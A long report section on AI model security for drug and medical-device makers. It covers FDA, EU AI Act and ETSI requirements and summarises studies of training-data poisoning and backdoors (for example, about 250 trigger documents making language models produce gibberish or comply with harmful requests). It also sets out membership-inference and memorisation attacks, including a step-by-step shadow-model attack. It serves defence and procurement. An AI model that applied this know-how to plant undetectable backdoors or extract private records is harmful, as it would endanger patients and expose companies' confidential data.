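The FDA had not finalised the draft by April 2026, when MedTech Dive reported that the agency's device centre still planned to do so but gave no date. The draft was on the B-list, the lower-priority part of the FDA's publication plan, which the agency would finish only if resources allowed. The draft also cites a 2023 version of the cybersecurity guidance that the FDA has since replaced. Manufacturers can still use the seven risks as a checklist, but a supplier that advertises compliance with "FDA AI guidance" based on this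 draft is claiming compliance with a proposal.

### The EU AI Act: Article 15 and the high-risk category

The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, applies across industries. Its heaviest duties apply to "high-risk" AI systems and fall mostly on the provider, the company that develops a system or has it developed and markets it under its own name. Article 15 requires a high-risk system to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout its life. The provider must state the accuracy figures in the instructions for use. Robustness means coping with errors and faults, and the Act suggests measures such as backup systems. If a system keeps learning in use, the provider must also reduce the risk that the system's biased outputs feed back into its training.

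Article 15's cybersecurity paragraph requires resilience against outsiders who try to alter the system's use, outputs or performance. Where appropriate, the provider must have measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control for data poisoning, model poisoning through ready-made components, adversarial inputs, confidentiality attacks and flaws in the model. Unlike the FDA's draft, these requirements are binding law, but Article 15 gives no threshold or test method. Technical standards are supposed to supply that detail, and their delay was one reason the high-risk rules were postponed.

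The postponement came with the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, which entered into force on 27 July 2026. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, high-risk systems in the fields listed in Annex III, such as employment and access to essential services, must comply from 2 December 2027. AI in products covered by the safety laws listed in section A of Annex I, which include the EU's regulations on medical devices and diagnostic tests, has until 2 August 2028. Under the Act's transitional rule, a system already on the market by the relevant date comes under the high-risk rules only if its design later changes significantly. A supplier planning a major redesign should therefore check whether the change will fall before or after that date.

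Under the EU AI Act, AI is high-risk if it is a medical device or a safety component of one, and the device needs a conformity assessment by an independent body before sale. A dosing model in an insulin pump meets both conditions. So does most software that helps doctors diagnose patients, because EU device law puts little of it in the lowest class, where manufacturers can certify themselves. Annex III of the Act also lists a few health uses that are high-risk regardless of device law, including systems that prioritise emergency patients.

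If a software firm supplies the dosing model to a pump maker, the pump maker is normally the provider and must meet Article 15. The Act also requires the two companies to agree in writing on the information, technical access and other help the software firm will give. This is stronger than the US position, where the software firm's obligations depend on what the manufacturer demands under its quality system.

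The European Commission can now limit individual AI Act requirements where product law already provides equivalent protection, so parts of Article 15 might never apply to some devices. The Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) would also revise the device regulations and amend the list in Annex I. Even with the delay, the EU's device regulation already requires manufacturers to take information security into account when they develop software.

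### Why much drug-development AI falls outside

Annex I does not list laws on medicines, and Annex III does not mention designing, testing or making drugs, so an AI system does not become high-risk merely because a pharmaceutical company uses it. The Act also exempts AI systems and models developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development. A model that proposes new molecules, such as the one Chai Discovery is building for Eli Lilly, would probably qualify. A biopsy-scoring tool built for clinical trials might qualify too, but if the supplier also sold it for diagnosing patients, device law and the high-risk rules would apply.

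The research exemption does not cover the vial model, because filling vials is manufacturing. The model is still probably not high-risk, because a vial of medicine is not an Annex I product and an ordinary inspection machine does not normally need an independent conformity assessment. The Omnibus narrows the term "safety component" to systems whose intended purpose, as the provider defines it, is to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety or property. Suppliers should not rely on the exclusion in its recitals for "non-safety related aspects for quality control operations", because a camera that rejects cracked, unsterile vials protects patients. According to the law firm Paul, Weiss, the Commission has published draft guidelines on classifying high-risk systems, which suppliers with borderline products should check.

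Neither product falls in the high-risk category, but the drug maker that buys the vial model still has to satisfy GMP inspectors. Early discovery mostly falls outside GxP too, so a customer that lets a supplier train on its confidential molecules has little product regulation to rely on and has to secure protection through the contract.

### ETSI EN 304 223: a voluntary baseline

*Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), from the European standards organisation ETSI, covers deployed AI systems in any industry, including those with deep neural networks, so a supplier can apply it to the vial model, the pump or the molecule designer. It grew out of a British government code of practice on AI security, as techUK's *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security* explains, and guidelines from the British and US cybersecurity agencies. ETSI published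 it as a technical specification in April 2025 and adopted it as a full European standard on 8 December 2025. National standards bodies had until 30 September 2026 to adopt it and withdraw any conflicting standards.

That deadline does not bind suppliers. Estonia's standards body, EVS, lists no directive or regulation behind the standard in its catalogue entry for *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025). A supplier that follows the standard may find Article 15 of the AI Act easier to meet, but should not present this as proof of compliance with the Act.

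The standard has 13 principles, from design to disposal, and separates requirements ("shall") from recommendations ("should"). For a supplier's contract or audit, the distinction is worth checking line by line. Developers shall:

- design systems to withstand adversarial attacks, unexpected inputs and failures;
- keep an audit trail for models, datasets and prompts;
- separate development and training environments from others, and give each person only the access they need;
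- assess the risks of outside components, and run their own evaluations on any released model they intend to use;
- publish cryptographic hashes of the model components they pass on;
- document where public training data came from and how they used them;
- test the security of every model before release;
- tell the customer about AI security threats that they cannot resolve.

ETSI realistically assumes that developers who use public data will usually discover poisoning after training, if at all. It therefore recommends recording the web address and time of collection, so that a developer who hears of a poisoned page can check whether its model was trained on it. The duty to disclose unresolved threats is unusually useful to customers, because suppliers prefer to describe the problems they have solved. A drug maker could ask the vial supplier for its list of unresolved threats and be suspicious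 if it is empty.

ETSI recommends but does not require several measures that a regulated customer might expect to be mandatory, including using independent security testers, sharing test findings with the customer and checking whether outputs allow someone to reconstruct the model or its training data. It also recommends treating a major update as a new model and repeating the security tests. For a retrained model this is stricter than the FDA's approach to algorithm changes, though the standard does not define "major". A customer can make these measures requirements in its contract. ETSI's companion document, TS 104 216, describes how to assess a system against the standard, so the customer can ask for results under each provision instead of a general statement of conformity.

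The five texts name the following attacks on models:

| Text | Legal status | Attacks on models named |
|---|---|---|
| Section 524B, U.S. Code | Statute, in force | None |
| FDA cybersecurity guidance, February 2026 (main text) | Non-binding guidance | None |
| FDA draft on AI-enabled devices, January 2025 | Draft of non-binding guidance | Data poisoning, backdoors, adversarial inputs, model inversion, model theft, data leakage |
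| EU AI Act, Article 15 | Statute, high-risk rules apply from December 2027 or August 2028 | Data poisoning, model poisoning, adversarial inputs, confidentiality attacks |
| ETSI EN 304 223 | Voluntary standard, published | Data poisoning, adversarial inputs, model inversion, membership inference, indirect prompt injection |

Prompt injection, in which an attacker gets a system to follow their instructions, is the most notable attack missing from the binding texts. ETSI's standard mentions it only in the introduction, not in the numbered provisions. Article 15's general duty of resilience would cover prompt injection against a high-risk system, and so would ETSI's provision on adversarial attacks. But a supplier that copies the attacks in its threat model from Article 15 or the FDA's draft would leave out prompt injection, the attack most specific to language models.

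## Experiments on tampered training data

Article 15 of the AI Act and the FDA's draft guidance on AI-enabled devices both mention data poisoning, but neither states how much corrupted data a model must withstand. Researchers have studied the effects of poisoning by deliberately corrupting training sets and comparing the resulting models with models trained on clean data. In some experiments, a few dozen images or a few hundred documents were enough to plant a working backdoor. Other attacks needed thousands of corrupted examples, and one failed completely.

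### How little is enough

The experiment closest to the vial camera used chest X-rays. Tamang (2026), in *Fusing Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering for Backdoor Detection*, trained small networks to recognise pneumonia from 4,708 public images. To plant a backdoor, Tamang added a small mark to some pneumonia images and labelled them as normal. When 1% of the training set (about 47 images) was corrupted, the networks classified 98.9% of marked pneumonia X-rays as normal. On unmarked X-rays they were right 86.9% of the time, compared with 86.6% for networks trained on clean data. The images were only 28 pixels wide, so corrupting the same share of images might not work on a production camera.

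For language models, the number of poisoned documents seems to matter more than their share of the training data. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion weights. They added 100, 250 or 500 documents that taught the model to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. The backdoor worked at every model size with 250 documents, but 100 were not enough. The largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, so 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training data for the smallest and 0.00016% for the largest. Earlier researchers had assumed that an attacker needs to poison a fixed percentage of the training data, which would make large datasets safer.

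Gibberish is easy to measure, but users would notice it quickly, so the team also tried other behaviours. In some experiments, the trigger made a model switch from English to German. In others, the team fine-tuned a finished model (trained it further on a smaller dataset) to comply with harmful requests after a trigger. The number of poisoned examples again mattered most in both cases.

Medical misinformation in training data can damage a model without any trigger. In a 2025 paper in *Nature Medicine*, Alber and colleagues replaced 0.001% of the tokens (words and word fragments) in the training text of medical language models with false medical claims. The resulting models repeated medical errors more often than clean ones but did equally well on the usual benchmarks. Replacing 0.001% of all the text can affect a much larger share of the text about one drug or vaccine.

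Abtahi, Seoane and colleagues (2026), in *Data Poisoning Vulnerabilities Across Health Care Artificial Intelligence Architectures*, reviewed 41 studies and concluded that 100 to 500 poisoned samples can compromise a healthcare model whatever the size of its dataset. Experiments on DNA models, which learn to continue a genetic sequence much as a language model continues a text, suggest that this conclusion is too general. Koilakos, Mouratidis and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026), in *Poisoning the Genome*, planted backdoors that made two such models produce a fixed, meaningless sequence after a trigger. They detected no effect when poisoned sequences made up less than about 0.35% of the training data. By roughly 0.8%, five of the six backdoors worked in at least about 80% of tests.

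The sixth never worked, even after about 27,000 poisoned examples, because its trigger ended in a fragment so common in natural DNA that the ordinary examples outweighed the poisoned ones. The team also fine-tuned a ready-made DNA model on 50,000 sequences. The trigger worked in 11.8% of tests when 860 of the sequences were poisoned, and in 76% when 1,720 were.

Damaging a model by flipping labels without a trigger took far more effort. Koilakos and colleagues trained a classifier to separate harmful from harmless variants of BRCA1, a gene linked to breast and ovarian cancer, and flipped labels in one region of the gene. They scored it by AUROC, where 1 means perfect separation and 0.5 means guessing. Flipping 10% of the region's labels lowered the score for that region only from 0.849 to 0.826. The classifier did worse than guessing only when they flipped more than 80%.

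Competition from clean data probably explains these differences. A backdoor teaches the model an exception for a cue that clean examples hardly ever contain, so little of the clean data counteracts it. An attacker who wants to change how the model handles ordinary inputs has to outweigh the clean examples of those inputs.

### Why acceptance tests miss a backdoor

Training adjusts the weights to reduce errors across the whole training set, and nearly all of that set is clean. The model can fit both kinds of example by learning the general rule from the clean images and an exception for images with the trigger. When the trigger is absent, the exception has almost no effect and the model answers much as a clean one would. A test score is an average over the images in the test set:

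measured accuracy = (1 − t) × accuracy on ordinary images + t × accuracy on triggered images

Here t is the share of test images that contain the trigger. It is normally zero, so the second term disappears. Suppose a vial model is right on 99% of ordinary images and wrong on every triggered one. Even if one test image in 10,000 contained the trigger, the measured accuracy would fall only from 99% to 98.99%.

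Backdoored models for other kinds of data also kept their accuracy on clean samples. *Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports this for models that make predictions from clinical notes, and the DNA models handled ordinary sequences as well as before. Small differences in accuracy don't reveal poisoning either. In Tamang's X-ray experiment, the poisoned and clean networks differed by 0.3 percentage points on average, while accuracy typically varied by two or three points between training runs. A customer usually has only one version of the model, so it has nothing to compare that version with.

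A bad model can also pass a test that covers the wrong subjects. In *Adversarial prompt and fine-tuning attacks threaten medical large language models*, Yang, Jin and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned several language models, including OpenAI's GPT-4o, on patient notes paired with deliberately harmful answers. GPT-4o recommended vaccination in 99.5% of cases after fine-tuning on good answers, but in only 20.4% after fine-tuning on harmful ones. Dangerous drug combinations rose from 0.5% to 60.2% of its recommendations. Most scores on three standard medical benchmarks changed by less than four points, though one fell by 6.5. The attack needed a large share of poisoned answers. Because it used no trigger, a few dozen test questions about vaccination would have exposed it.

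Photographing ten times as many ordinary vials for its acceptance test would do little to help a drug maker detect a backdoor. In the DNA models, several triggers with one altered letter still worked between 26% and 86% of the time, so natural variation could set off such a backdoor by accident. But Souly and colleagues found that their language models behaved normally after phrases that only resembled the trigger. A customer that wants assurance about backdoors has to examine how the supplier handled the training data.

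### Countermeasures in the training pipeline

Published detection rates exist for only some of a supplier's countermeasures, and they come from data quite unlike vial images.

A supplier that uses approved data sources keeps a list of where training data may come from, checks each source before adding it and rejects data from anywhere else. For the vial model, the list might name particular filling lines and cameras. The closest measurement concerns AI agents that search for and analyse public datasets. In *Distributed Denial of Science*, Gyevnár, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2026) planted one manipulated dataset per topic for three such agents to find. In about half of 450 runs without safeguards, the agents adopted the dataset's false findings with no caveat.

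The researchers then had the agents audit each dataset by checking the papers that cited it, its downloads and ratings, statistical oddities, agreement with related datasets and signs of deliberate manipulation. Uncritical use of the false findings fell to zero. The agents flagged the manipulation in 77% of runs and wrongly advised against a genuine dataset in 2%. Disagreement with related datasets was the strongest warning sign. A supplier can apply the same checks to public training data, but the researchers measured these rates on tables about social topics such as hiring and traffic stops, and against attackers who had not adapted to the audit.

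A snapshot is a fixed copy of the dataset, and the supplier stores a checksum (a hash) for every file in it. Recomputing the hashes before training reveals practically every change since the snapshot, unless the attacker can also rewrite the list of hashes. False alarms come only from legitimate changes, such as a corrected label. Hashes do not reveal poison added before the snapshot. Koilakos and colleagues cite an estimate by Carlini and colleagues that about $60 would be enough to poison 0.01% of a web-scale dataset, in part through edits made shortly before the collectors take their snapshot. After an attack, the supplier can compare old snapshots to find out when the bad data arrived.

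In an independent label review, a second person labels images without seeing the first answer, and a third settles disagreements. If the supplier rechecks a random 5% of 20,000 vial images and the reviewer recognises every wrong label, the chance of finding at least one label flipped by an attacker is about 92% when 50 were flipped, but only 40% when 10 were. A single wrong label also looks like an honest mistake, so the supplier should recheck other work by the same labeller whenever the review finds a cracked vial marked as good.

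Review works less well when the falsehood is not visible. In an experiment in *Knowledge Poisoning Attacks on Medical Multi-Modal Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026), two PhD candidates in medicine looked for poisoned passages among 200 medical texts. Their F1 score, which combines the share of poisoned texts found with the share of flags that were correct, averaged 0.49 out of 1 when 20 texts were poisoned and 0.09 when only two were. The experiment had only two readers, and the texts were references for a language model to look up, not training labels. A crack in a vial is easier to see than a subtly wrong medical claim, but reviewers could still miss clean-label poisoning.

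Outlier screening relies on the fact that poisoned images often produce different activity inside the trained network from genuine images with the same label. In one method, activation clustering, a program splits the images under each label into two groups by this activity. It flags the smaller group if that group contains no more than 35% of the images. Tamang tested the method on the X-rays and on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small everyday photographs:

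| Share of training set poisoned | Poisoned X-rays found | Poisoned everyday photographs found |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99.6% | 91.6% |
| 5% | 99.8% | 96.0% |
| 10% | 99.5% | 0% |

The backdoor worked in 97% of tests in the case where screening found nothing. Poisoned photographs made up half of the images under their label in that case, so there was probably no minority small enough to flag, though Tamang did not confirm this. Spectral analysis, a second screening method, also did little better than chance there, for unknown reasons. On clean data, clustering raised no false alarms with the X-rays. With the photographs, it raised none in three runs but flagged about 3% of the images in each of the other two (at least 1,499 of 50,000). Tamang did not test attacks designed to evade screening.

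A supplier that uses outlier screening should therefore test it on its own data. It can plant known poison in a separate copy of the vial images, run the screening and give the customer the detection rate, along with the false-alarm rate on clean images.

Checks against trusted knowledge compare the data, or the model's answers, with something the attacker does not control. Alber and colleagues compared their models' answers with a knowledge graph, a database of established relations between diseases, drugs and other medical concepts. The method caught 91.9% of harmful passages with an F1 score of 85.7%, which implies that about one in five of the passages it flagged was not harmful. It screens answers, not training data, so the model remains poisoned. For vials, the supplier could leak-test a sample of those labelled good, since a leak test does not depend on the labels. DNA databases are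 harder to check, because a person cannot tell by reading a sequence whether someone has altered it.

Restricted write access limits who can add, relabel or delete training data, and a log links each change to a person. The restriction is meant to prevent attacks, not detect them, so it has no detection rate. Its value depends on how much data one account can change. If 47 images or 250 documents are enough for a backdoor, a single labeller with normal permissions may be able to plant one. The supplier can require a second person to approve each batch, and can use the log to remove everything a suspect account contributed.

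A supplier that finds poison could try to repair the model, but the evidence favours retraining from a known clean state. Souly and colleagues continued to train backdoored models on clean text for at least 1,700 more steps, and the backdoors weakened only slowly. Yang and colleagues noticed that poisoned fine-tuning left unusually large values in the weights and tried shrinking them. At best, this reduced the attack's success rate from 100% to 72%, in the case concerning unnecessary X-rays. *BAPLe++* (2026) reports that backdoors in medical imaging models can outlast the model in which an attacker planted them and may spread between institutions.

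Retraining requires data and weights from before the tampering, so the supplier has to keep old snapshots. Abtahi and colleagues estimate, based on expert judgement, that poisoning in healthcare would commonly go unnoticed for six to 12 months, and sometimes for years. A supplier that deletes its snapshots after three months may therefore have no clean one left when it discovers the poisoning.

### Whether an attacker could reach a closed dataset

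In all these experiments, the researchers poisoned the data themselves, so the results show what corrupted training data can do but not how likely an attacker is to get them into a training set. A curated pharmaceutical dataset is a much harder target than the public web. The vial images, for example, come from known equipment and sit on servers that an anonymous outsider cannot upload to. Souly and colleagues acknowledge that researchers have studied the practicalities of poisoning less for fine-tuning data than for web data. Abtahi and colleagues describe eight hypothetical attack scenarios and rate their own confidence in each as medium or low.

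The people who work on a closed dataset could still tamper with it. Abtahi and colleagues concentrate on staff who add data as part of their job, such as radiology technicians, pathology staff and data analysts. They could tamper with the data without access to the model's code or the training computers. In one scenario, an insider slips about 250 tampered images into a set of a million. Contract labellers are in a similar position. Souly and colleagues note that developers often get fine-tuning data from outside contractors, whose workforce an attacker could infiltrate. In a set of 20,000 vial images, the 1% tampering rate from the X-ray experiment would be 200 images, which one person could probably label in a day.

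Public data can also enter a closed pipeline through a pretrained model. According to *BAPLe++*, developers often train or adapt medical imaging models with public datasets and openly shared weights. The public databases used to train DNA models accept submissions from a wide community. A supplier can inherit a backdoor this way even if it guards its own images and signs the finished model.

This reply shows that attackers could tamper with training data, but not that they do. Doubt about real attacks is most justified for a model that the supplier trained from scratch on images its own employees collected and labelled, and much less justified for a clinical language model built on public text and fine-tuned on answers written by contractors. Many products fall between these two, so the customer should ask where the starting weights came from, who labelled the data and who could change them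 afterwards.

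## Experiments on private data leaking from trained models

A model trained on clean data can still reveal some of that data to its users. A language model trained on clinical notes could disclose a patient's diagnosis, and a model that predicts the properties of molecules could reveal that a company has made a compound it has not yet patented. Even the vial model could reveal, for example, how often one drug maker's vials crack, if the supplier trained it on images from several plants.

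Customers worry most about shared models, because the other users are often their competitors. Oldenhof, Ács and colleagues (2022) explain in *Industry-Scale Orchestrated Federated Learning for Drug Discovery* that drug companies treat their chemical and test data as trade secrets because patents do not yet protect most of it. A rival learns something about a company's plans just by finding out that it has tested a certain compound.

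### Finding a company's molecules in a model

Researchers usually measure leakage with membership inference, which tests whether an attacker can tell if a record was in the training data. If the attacker can't, attacks that try to reconstruct the record will probably fail too. In *Publishing neural networks in drug discovery might compromise training data privacy*, Krüger, Östman and colleagues (2025) ran membership inference attacks on networks that predict molecular properties.

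Researchers trained networks on part of each of four datasets and kept an equally large part out of training. They then tested whether an attack could tell the two groups of molecules apart. The smallest training set had 859 molecules, labelled by whether they pass from the blood into the brain. The largest had 137,853, labelled by whether they block a potassium channel, an effect that can make a drug toxic to the heart. The attacker could submit molecules and read the network's output scores but could not see its weights, much like a customer of an online prediction service.

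One of the two attacks, the likelihood ratio attack, works in four steps:

1. The attacker collects similar molecules and trains several "shadow" models on them (ten in this experiment). Some train on the molecule in question and others do not.
2. The attacker records each shadow model's confidence in the molecule's correct label, then fits one bell curve to the models that trained on it and another to the rest.
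3. The attacker submits the molecule to the real model and reads its confidence.
4. If that confidence fits the first curve much better than the second, the attacker concludes that the molecule was in the training data.

The researchers first counted only the molecules that an attack identified with no false alarms. On the smallest dataset, the attacks typically found 9 to 26 of the 859 training molecules, compared with two by guessing. In one representative run, the likelihood ratio attack found 23, and adding the second attack raised the total to 53. When the researchers allowed ten false alarms, the likelihood ratio attack alone found 100.

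Larger training sets leaked a smaller share of their molecules. Networks that received each molecule as a graph of atoms and bonds leaked least, with identification rates about 66% lower on average than those of the other networks. On the two larger datasets, attacks on these graph networks did no better than guessing. The graph networks were also among the most accurate, so a supplier may be able to reduce leakage by using them without making predictions worse.

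The averages understate the risk to the most valuable molecules. Of the 23 molecules identified in the representative run, 21 belonged to the rarer of the two classes, which in drug screening usually contains the few active compounds. For some networks trained on the larger datasets, the attacks identified molecules in the rare class at up to 20 times the rate for the whole training set. Molecules unlike the rest of the training data also tended to be easier to identify, and a company's new compounds are likely to be among them.

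However, the attack only tests guesses, so the attacker must already have a molecule in mind. The attacker also needs similar data for the shadow models, and Krüger and colleagues acknowledge that a competitor may have none if the chemistry is new. Nobody could copy a whole compound library this way, but a competitor working on the same protein could well have the right candidates to test.

Image models have a similar weakness. Krüger and colleagues cite earlier attacks on models for everyday images and tabular data, which identified 0.8% to 7.8% of the models' training records without a false alarm. A supplier of models trained on patients' scans therefore has good reason to run such attacks on its own product.

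### Patients' records in clinical language models

Language models can write out text they have memorised, as well as confirm an attacker's guess. In *Clinically Grounded Privacy Evaluation of Medical LMs*, Ronaghi, Tonekaboni and colleagues (2026) continued training a language model with 9 billion weights on 378,035 identifiable notes about 26,948 patients of US family practices. They then had the model write notes about particular patients and varied how much the attacker knew about each one.

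When the prompt contained only facts an acquaintance might know, such as age, job and number of children, the model reproduced very little of the patients' notes and revealed diagnoses no better than chance. When the prompt contained the patient's name and date of birth, the date of the last visit, the provider's name and the location of the practice, the model copied passages from the patient's own notes in 95.9% of attempts, drawing on 2.81 different notes on average. A billing clerk or a relative who has seen an appointment reminder could know all of these details.

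About 36% of the matching tokens came from harmless template text, such as section headings and standard lists of symptoms the patient did not have. The researchers therefore also measured whether the generated notes revealed sensitive diagnoses, verbatim or reworded. They compared patients in the training data with similar patients outside it, to separate memorised facts from guesses based on age and sex. With the appointment details, the AUROC was 0.91 for abortion and 0.82 for HIV, where 0.5 is chance.

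These figures are close to a worst case, because all the patients had at least one sensitive diagnosis and the researchers tested the model without the filters and instructions that a finished product would normally have. Removing names before training should make such prompts much less effective. But *Constructing and Validating Memorisation Audits for EHR Foundation Models* (2026) warns that this may not be enough, because a combination of clinical events can identify a patient as reliably as a name. Suppliers can also reduce duplicate text in the training data. Doctors often copy text from one note into the next, and language models are more likely to memorise repeated passages.

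Some health models work with coded events, such as diagnoses and prescriptions, and predict what comes next. Their leakage is harder to measure because a model that correctly predicts insulin after a diabetes diagnosis may have memorised the patient's record or learned common practice. *An Investigation of Memorization Risk in Healthcare Foundation Models* (2025) proposes six tests for such models, two of which assess the risk to individual patients. The tests require only prompting the model, so a hospital that supplied records could run them without seeing the weights. The hospital should ask for the worst results as well as the average, because the average can hide serious leakage about a few patients.

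### Differential privacy

Differential privacy gives a mathematical limit on what a finished model can reveal about any one record. Let M be a training procedure that involves some randomness, D a dataset, and D′ the same dataset with one record removed. The procedure is differentially private if, for every set S of possible resulting models,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

and the same holds with D and D′ exchanged. When ε is small, training produces almost the same range of models with or without the record. The second number, δ, allows for a small probability that this limit fails. It should be far smaller than one divided by the number of records.

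The definition leads directly to a limit on membership inference. Let S contain all the models for which an attacker would answer "this record was in the training data". If the record was there, the probability of that answer is the attacker's true-positive rate. If it was not, the probability is the false-positive rate. Therefore:

true-positive rate ≤ e^ε × false-positive rate + δ

For an attacker who accepts a false-positive rate of 0.1%, and with δ small enough to ignore, the limits are:

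| ε | e^ε | Highest possible true-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 | 0.27% |
| 2 | 7.4 | 0.74% |
| 4 | 55 | 5.5% |
| 8 | 2,981 | No limit (the formula gives 298%) |

At ε = 8 the formula gives a limit above 100%, so it guarantees nothing at this false-positive rate. Applying the definition to the opposite answer ("this record was not there") gives a second limit of 99.97%, which is hardly more useful. A model with ε = 8 may still resist every known attack, but the supplier has to show this with attack tests.

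A customer can also use the formula to check a supplier's claim. In Krüger and colleagues' run with ten false alarms, the attack identified 11.6% of the training molecules at a false-positive rate of 1.1%. If a supplier had claimed ε = 1 for that network, the attack would have refuted the claim, because ε = 1 would have limited the share identified to about 3%.

The customer should ask what the supplier counts as one record. Ronaghi and colleagues' dataset had about 14 notes per patient. If a supplier protects single notes at ε = 1, the guarantee for a patient with 14 notes weakens to ε = 14, which gives practically no protection. Differential privacy also does not hide facts about the dataset as a whole, such as a plant's overall rate of cracked vials.

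The training program achieves the guarantee by capping each record's influence on each change to the weights and then adding random noise. NIST cites an experiment in which this method stopped attackers from extracting social security numbers from a language model. The noise also hides some of what the model should learn, so a smaller ε usually means lower accuracy.

Pejo, Remeli and colleagues (2022), in *Collaborative Drug Discovery*, call the loss of accuracy from differential privacy "intolerable" for drug discovery. They studied a shared model like the one that ten drug companies trained in the MELLODDY project, which rejected differential privacy for the same reason. MELLODDY's shared models were typically only 2% to 4% better at the main prediction tasks than the companies' own, so even a small loss could have removed the reason to collaborate. Pejo and colleagues found that thresholding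 the model's weights reduced leakage without lowering quality too much, but thresholding gives no formal guarantee. The loss of accuracy from differential privacy depends heavily on the data, so a supplier that offers it should report accuracy with and without it on the customer's own test set, along with ε, δ and the unit protected.

### Separate models and limited answers

The simplest protection is to give each customer a separate model. The supplier stores each customer's data in a separate account for that customer, with its own encryption key, and fine-tunes a copy of a shared base model there. The fine-tuned weights stay in the same account because they can also reveal the data. As long as nothing from the account is used to update the base model, an attack on another customer's copy cannot reveal this customer's molecules.

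Suppliers often fail to keep customers' data separate because the data can mix indirectly, such as through corrected predictions collected from all customers to improve the next base model, a shared log of prompts, or a sub-supplier's model. Drug Discovery News reports that Revvity Signals, which sells laboratory software, designed its AI features to keep customers' data out of the outside models built into its products. Apheris, a supplier of software for drug discovery, lets customers fine-tune models inside their own infrastructure, which avoids much of the problem. A contract can also ban training on customer data, but the ban is easier to verify if the data never reach the supplier.

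The drawback is that each model learns from only one company's data. If a vial supplier keeps each plant's data separate, one plant's model cannot learn from another plant's photographs of a rare crack.

A supplier can also limit what the model returns. Krüger and colleagues' attacks relied on exact output scores, so a supplier could round the scores, return only the final label, or restrict the number of queries. Returning only the label works for the vial camera, which just has to output "accept" or "reject", but not for a chemist who needs scores to rank a thousand molecules. These limits make attacks harder but don't rule them out, since some membership attacks need only labels. They also slow down attempts to steal the model by querying it. For a clinical language model, a filter could block long passages copied from the training notes, but it would miss a diagnosis expressed in different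 words. None of these measures help once a customer has the weights, because the customer can then run the model without them.

### Training together without pooling data

Federated training lets several companies improve one model while each keeps its data. The model travels to the data:

1. A coordinator sends the current model to every company.
2. Each company trains it on its own data, inside its own systems.
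3. The company sends back only an update, meaning the resulting changes to the weights or the calculations behind them.
4. The coordinator combines the updates into a new model and sends it out for the next round.

Some information about training data can leave a company even when the data itself does not. NIST distinguishes attacks on model updates from attacks on the finished model. An update is calculated from training examples, so it can reveal them. Oldenhof and colleagues report that membership inference on a single company's update was more than 90% accurate in the MELLODDY project.

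MELLODDY ran from 2019 to 2022 and was the first industrial-scale federated project in drug discovery. The main tasks used data on about 20 million compounds. Each company removed the names of its tests and converted chemical structures into fingerprints, strings of numbers that encode parts of a molecule. This offered limited protection, since Pejo and colleagues assume an attacker can work back from a fingerprint to the molecule. The network had a shared trunk, which all ten companies trained, and a private head for each company, which never left that company and turned the trunk's output into predictions for its own tests.

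To protect the trunk updates, MELLODDY used secure aggregation, which lets a coordinator add up numbers it cannot read. Suppose three companies want to change one weight by 5, 2 and −4. Each pair first agrees on a secret random number, which one company adds and the other subtracts. With secrets of 70 (first and second company), 15 (first and third) and 40 (second and third), the calculation is:

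- The first company sends 5 + 70 + 15 = 90.
- The second company sends 2 − 70 + 40 = −28.
- The third company sends −4 − 15 − 40 = −59.

The coordinator adds these and gets 3, the correct total, without learning any company's number. In MELLODDY, each company also added another secret number that all the companies knew but the coordinator did not, so the coordinator could not read the total either.

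The companies still received the total, so one of them could find out that somebody had trained on a certain compound but not, in principle, who. Pejo and colleagues showed that this anonymity breaks down when a company joins or leaves during training. If signs of a compound appear in the round when a new company joins, the compound probably belongs to that company. MELLODDY addressed this by keeping all partners in every round. Oldenhof and colleagues suggest a legal rule that companies may join or leave only in groups.

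The project's risk analysis also assumed that everyone would follow the protocol and only try to learn what they could from it. Oldenhof and colleagues argue that a company has little reason to poison a model it wants to use. This is plausible for a company but less so for a disgruntled employee. Secure aggregation also makes poisoning harder to trace, because nobody can inspect a single company's update. The coordinator could cheat too. *Analysis of Privacy Leakage in Federated Large Language Models* shows that a dishonest server can manipulate the weights it sends to participants so that their replies reveal whether a record is in a participant's data.

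MELLODDY dealt with part of this risk through audits. An outside firm, Cirosec, examined the security of the whole platform, and experts from each drug company reviewed the findings and the code before all partners approved it. After that, at least three drug companies had to review every code change before it went live. A customer of a commercial platform could ask for a similar arrangement.

*MELLODDY* (2022) reports that all ten companies improved at least some of their models. But a former AstraZeneca scientist told Amsen (2026), in *Pharma Learns to Share as Their AI Demands More Data*, that companies contributing a lot of data gained little, while those contributing little gained more. The large contributors also had the most to lose from a leak.

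### Confidential computing

Ordinary encryption protects data in storage and in transit, but a computer normally has to decrypt them to work on them. Whoever controls the machine could then read them from its memory. Confidential computing closes this gap with special processor hardware:

1. The processor creates a protected area whose memory it encrypts, so that the operator of the machine cannot read it.
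2. It issues a signed report with a hash of the program loaded there, a step called attestation.
3. The customer checks that the hash matches a program it has approved, and only then releases the key to its data.
4. The program decrypts the data inside the protected area, trains the model and releases only the result.

The method suits a drug maker that wants a supplier to train on its data without letting the supplier's staff or cloud host see them. In federated training, it could also let the coordinator's computer decrypt and combine the updates without exposing them to the operator. However, the customer has to trust the chip maker, and researchers have repeatedly found ways to extract secrets from such hardware. The finished model also leaks as much as if the supplier had trained it on an ordinary server, so confidential computing does not address Krüger and colleagues' findings.

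### What current collaborations disclose

Eli Lilly launched TuneLab in September 2025, and the biotech firms that use it help improve Lilly's models through federated training. In *Lilly launches TuneLab, sharing AI drug-discovery models with biotechs*, Buntz (2025) reports that TuneLab runs on a Rhino Federated Computing platform that uses the open-source software NVIDIA FLARE. By April 2026, Lilly had accepted about 50 of more than 600 applicants, according to Amsen.

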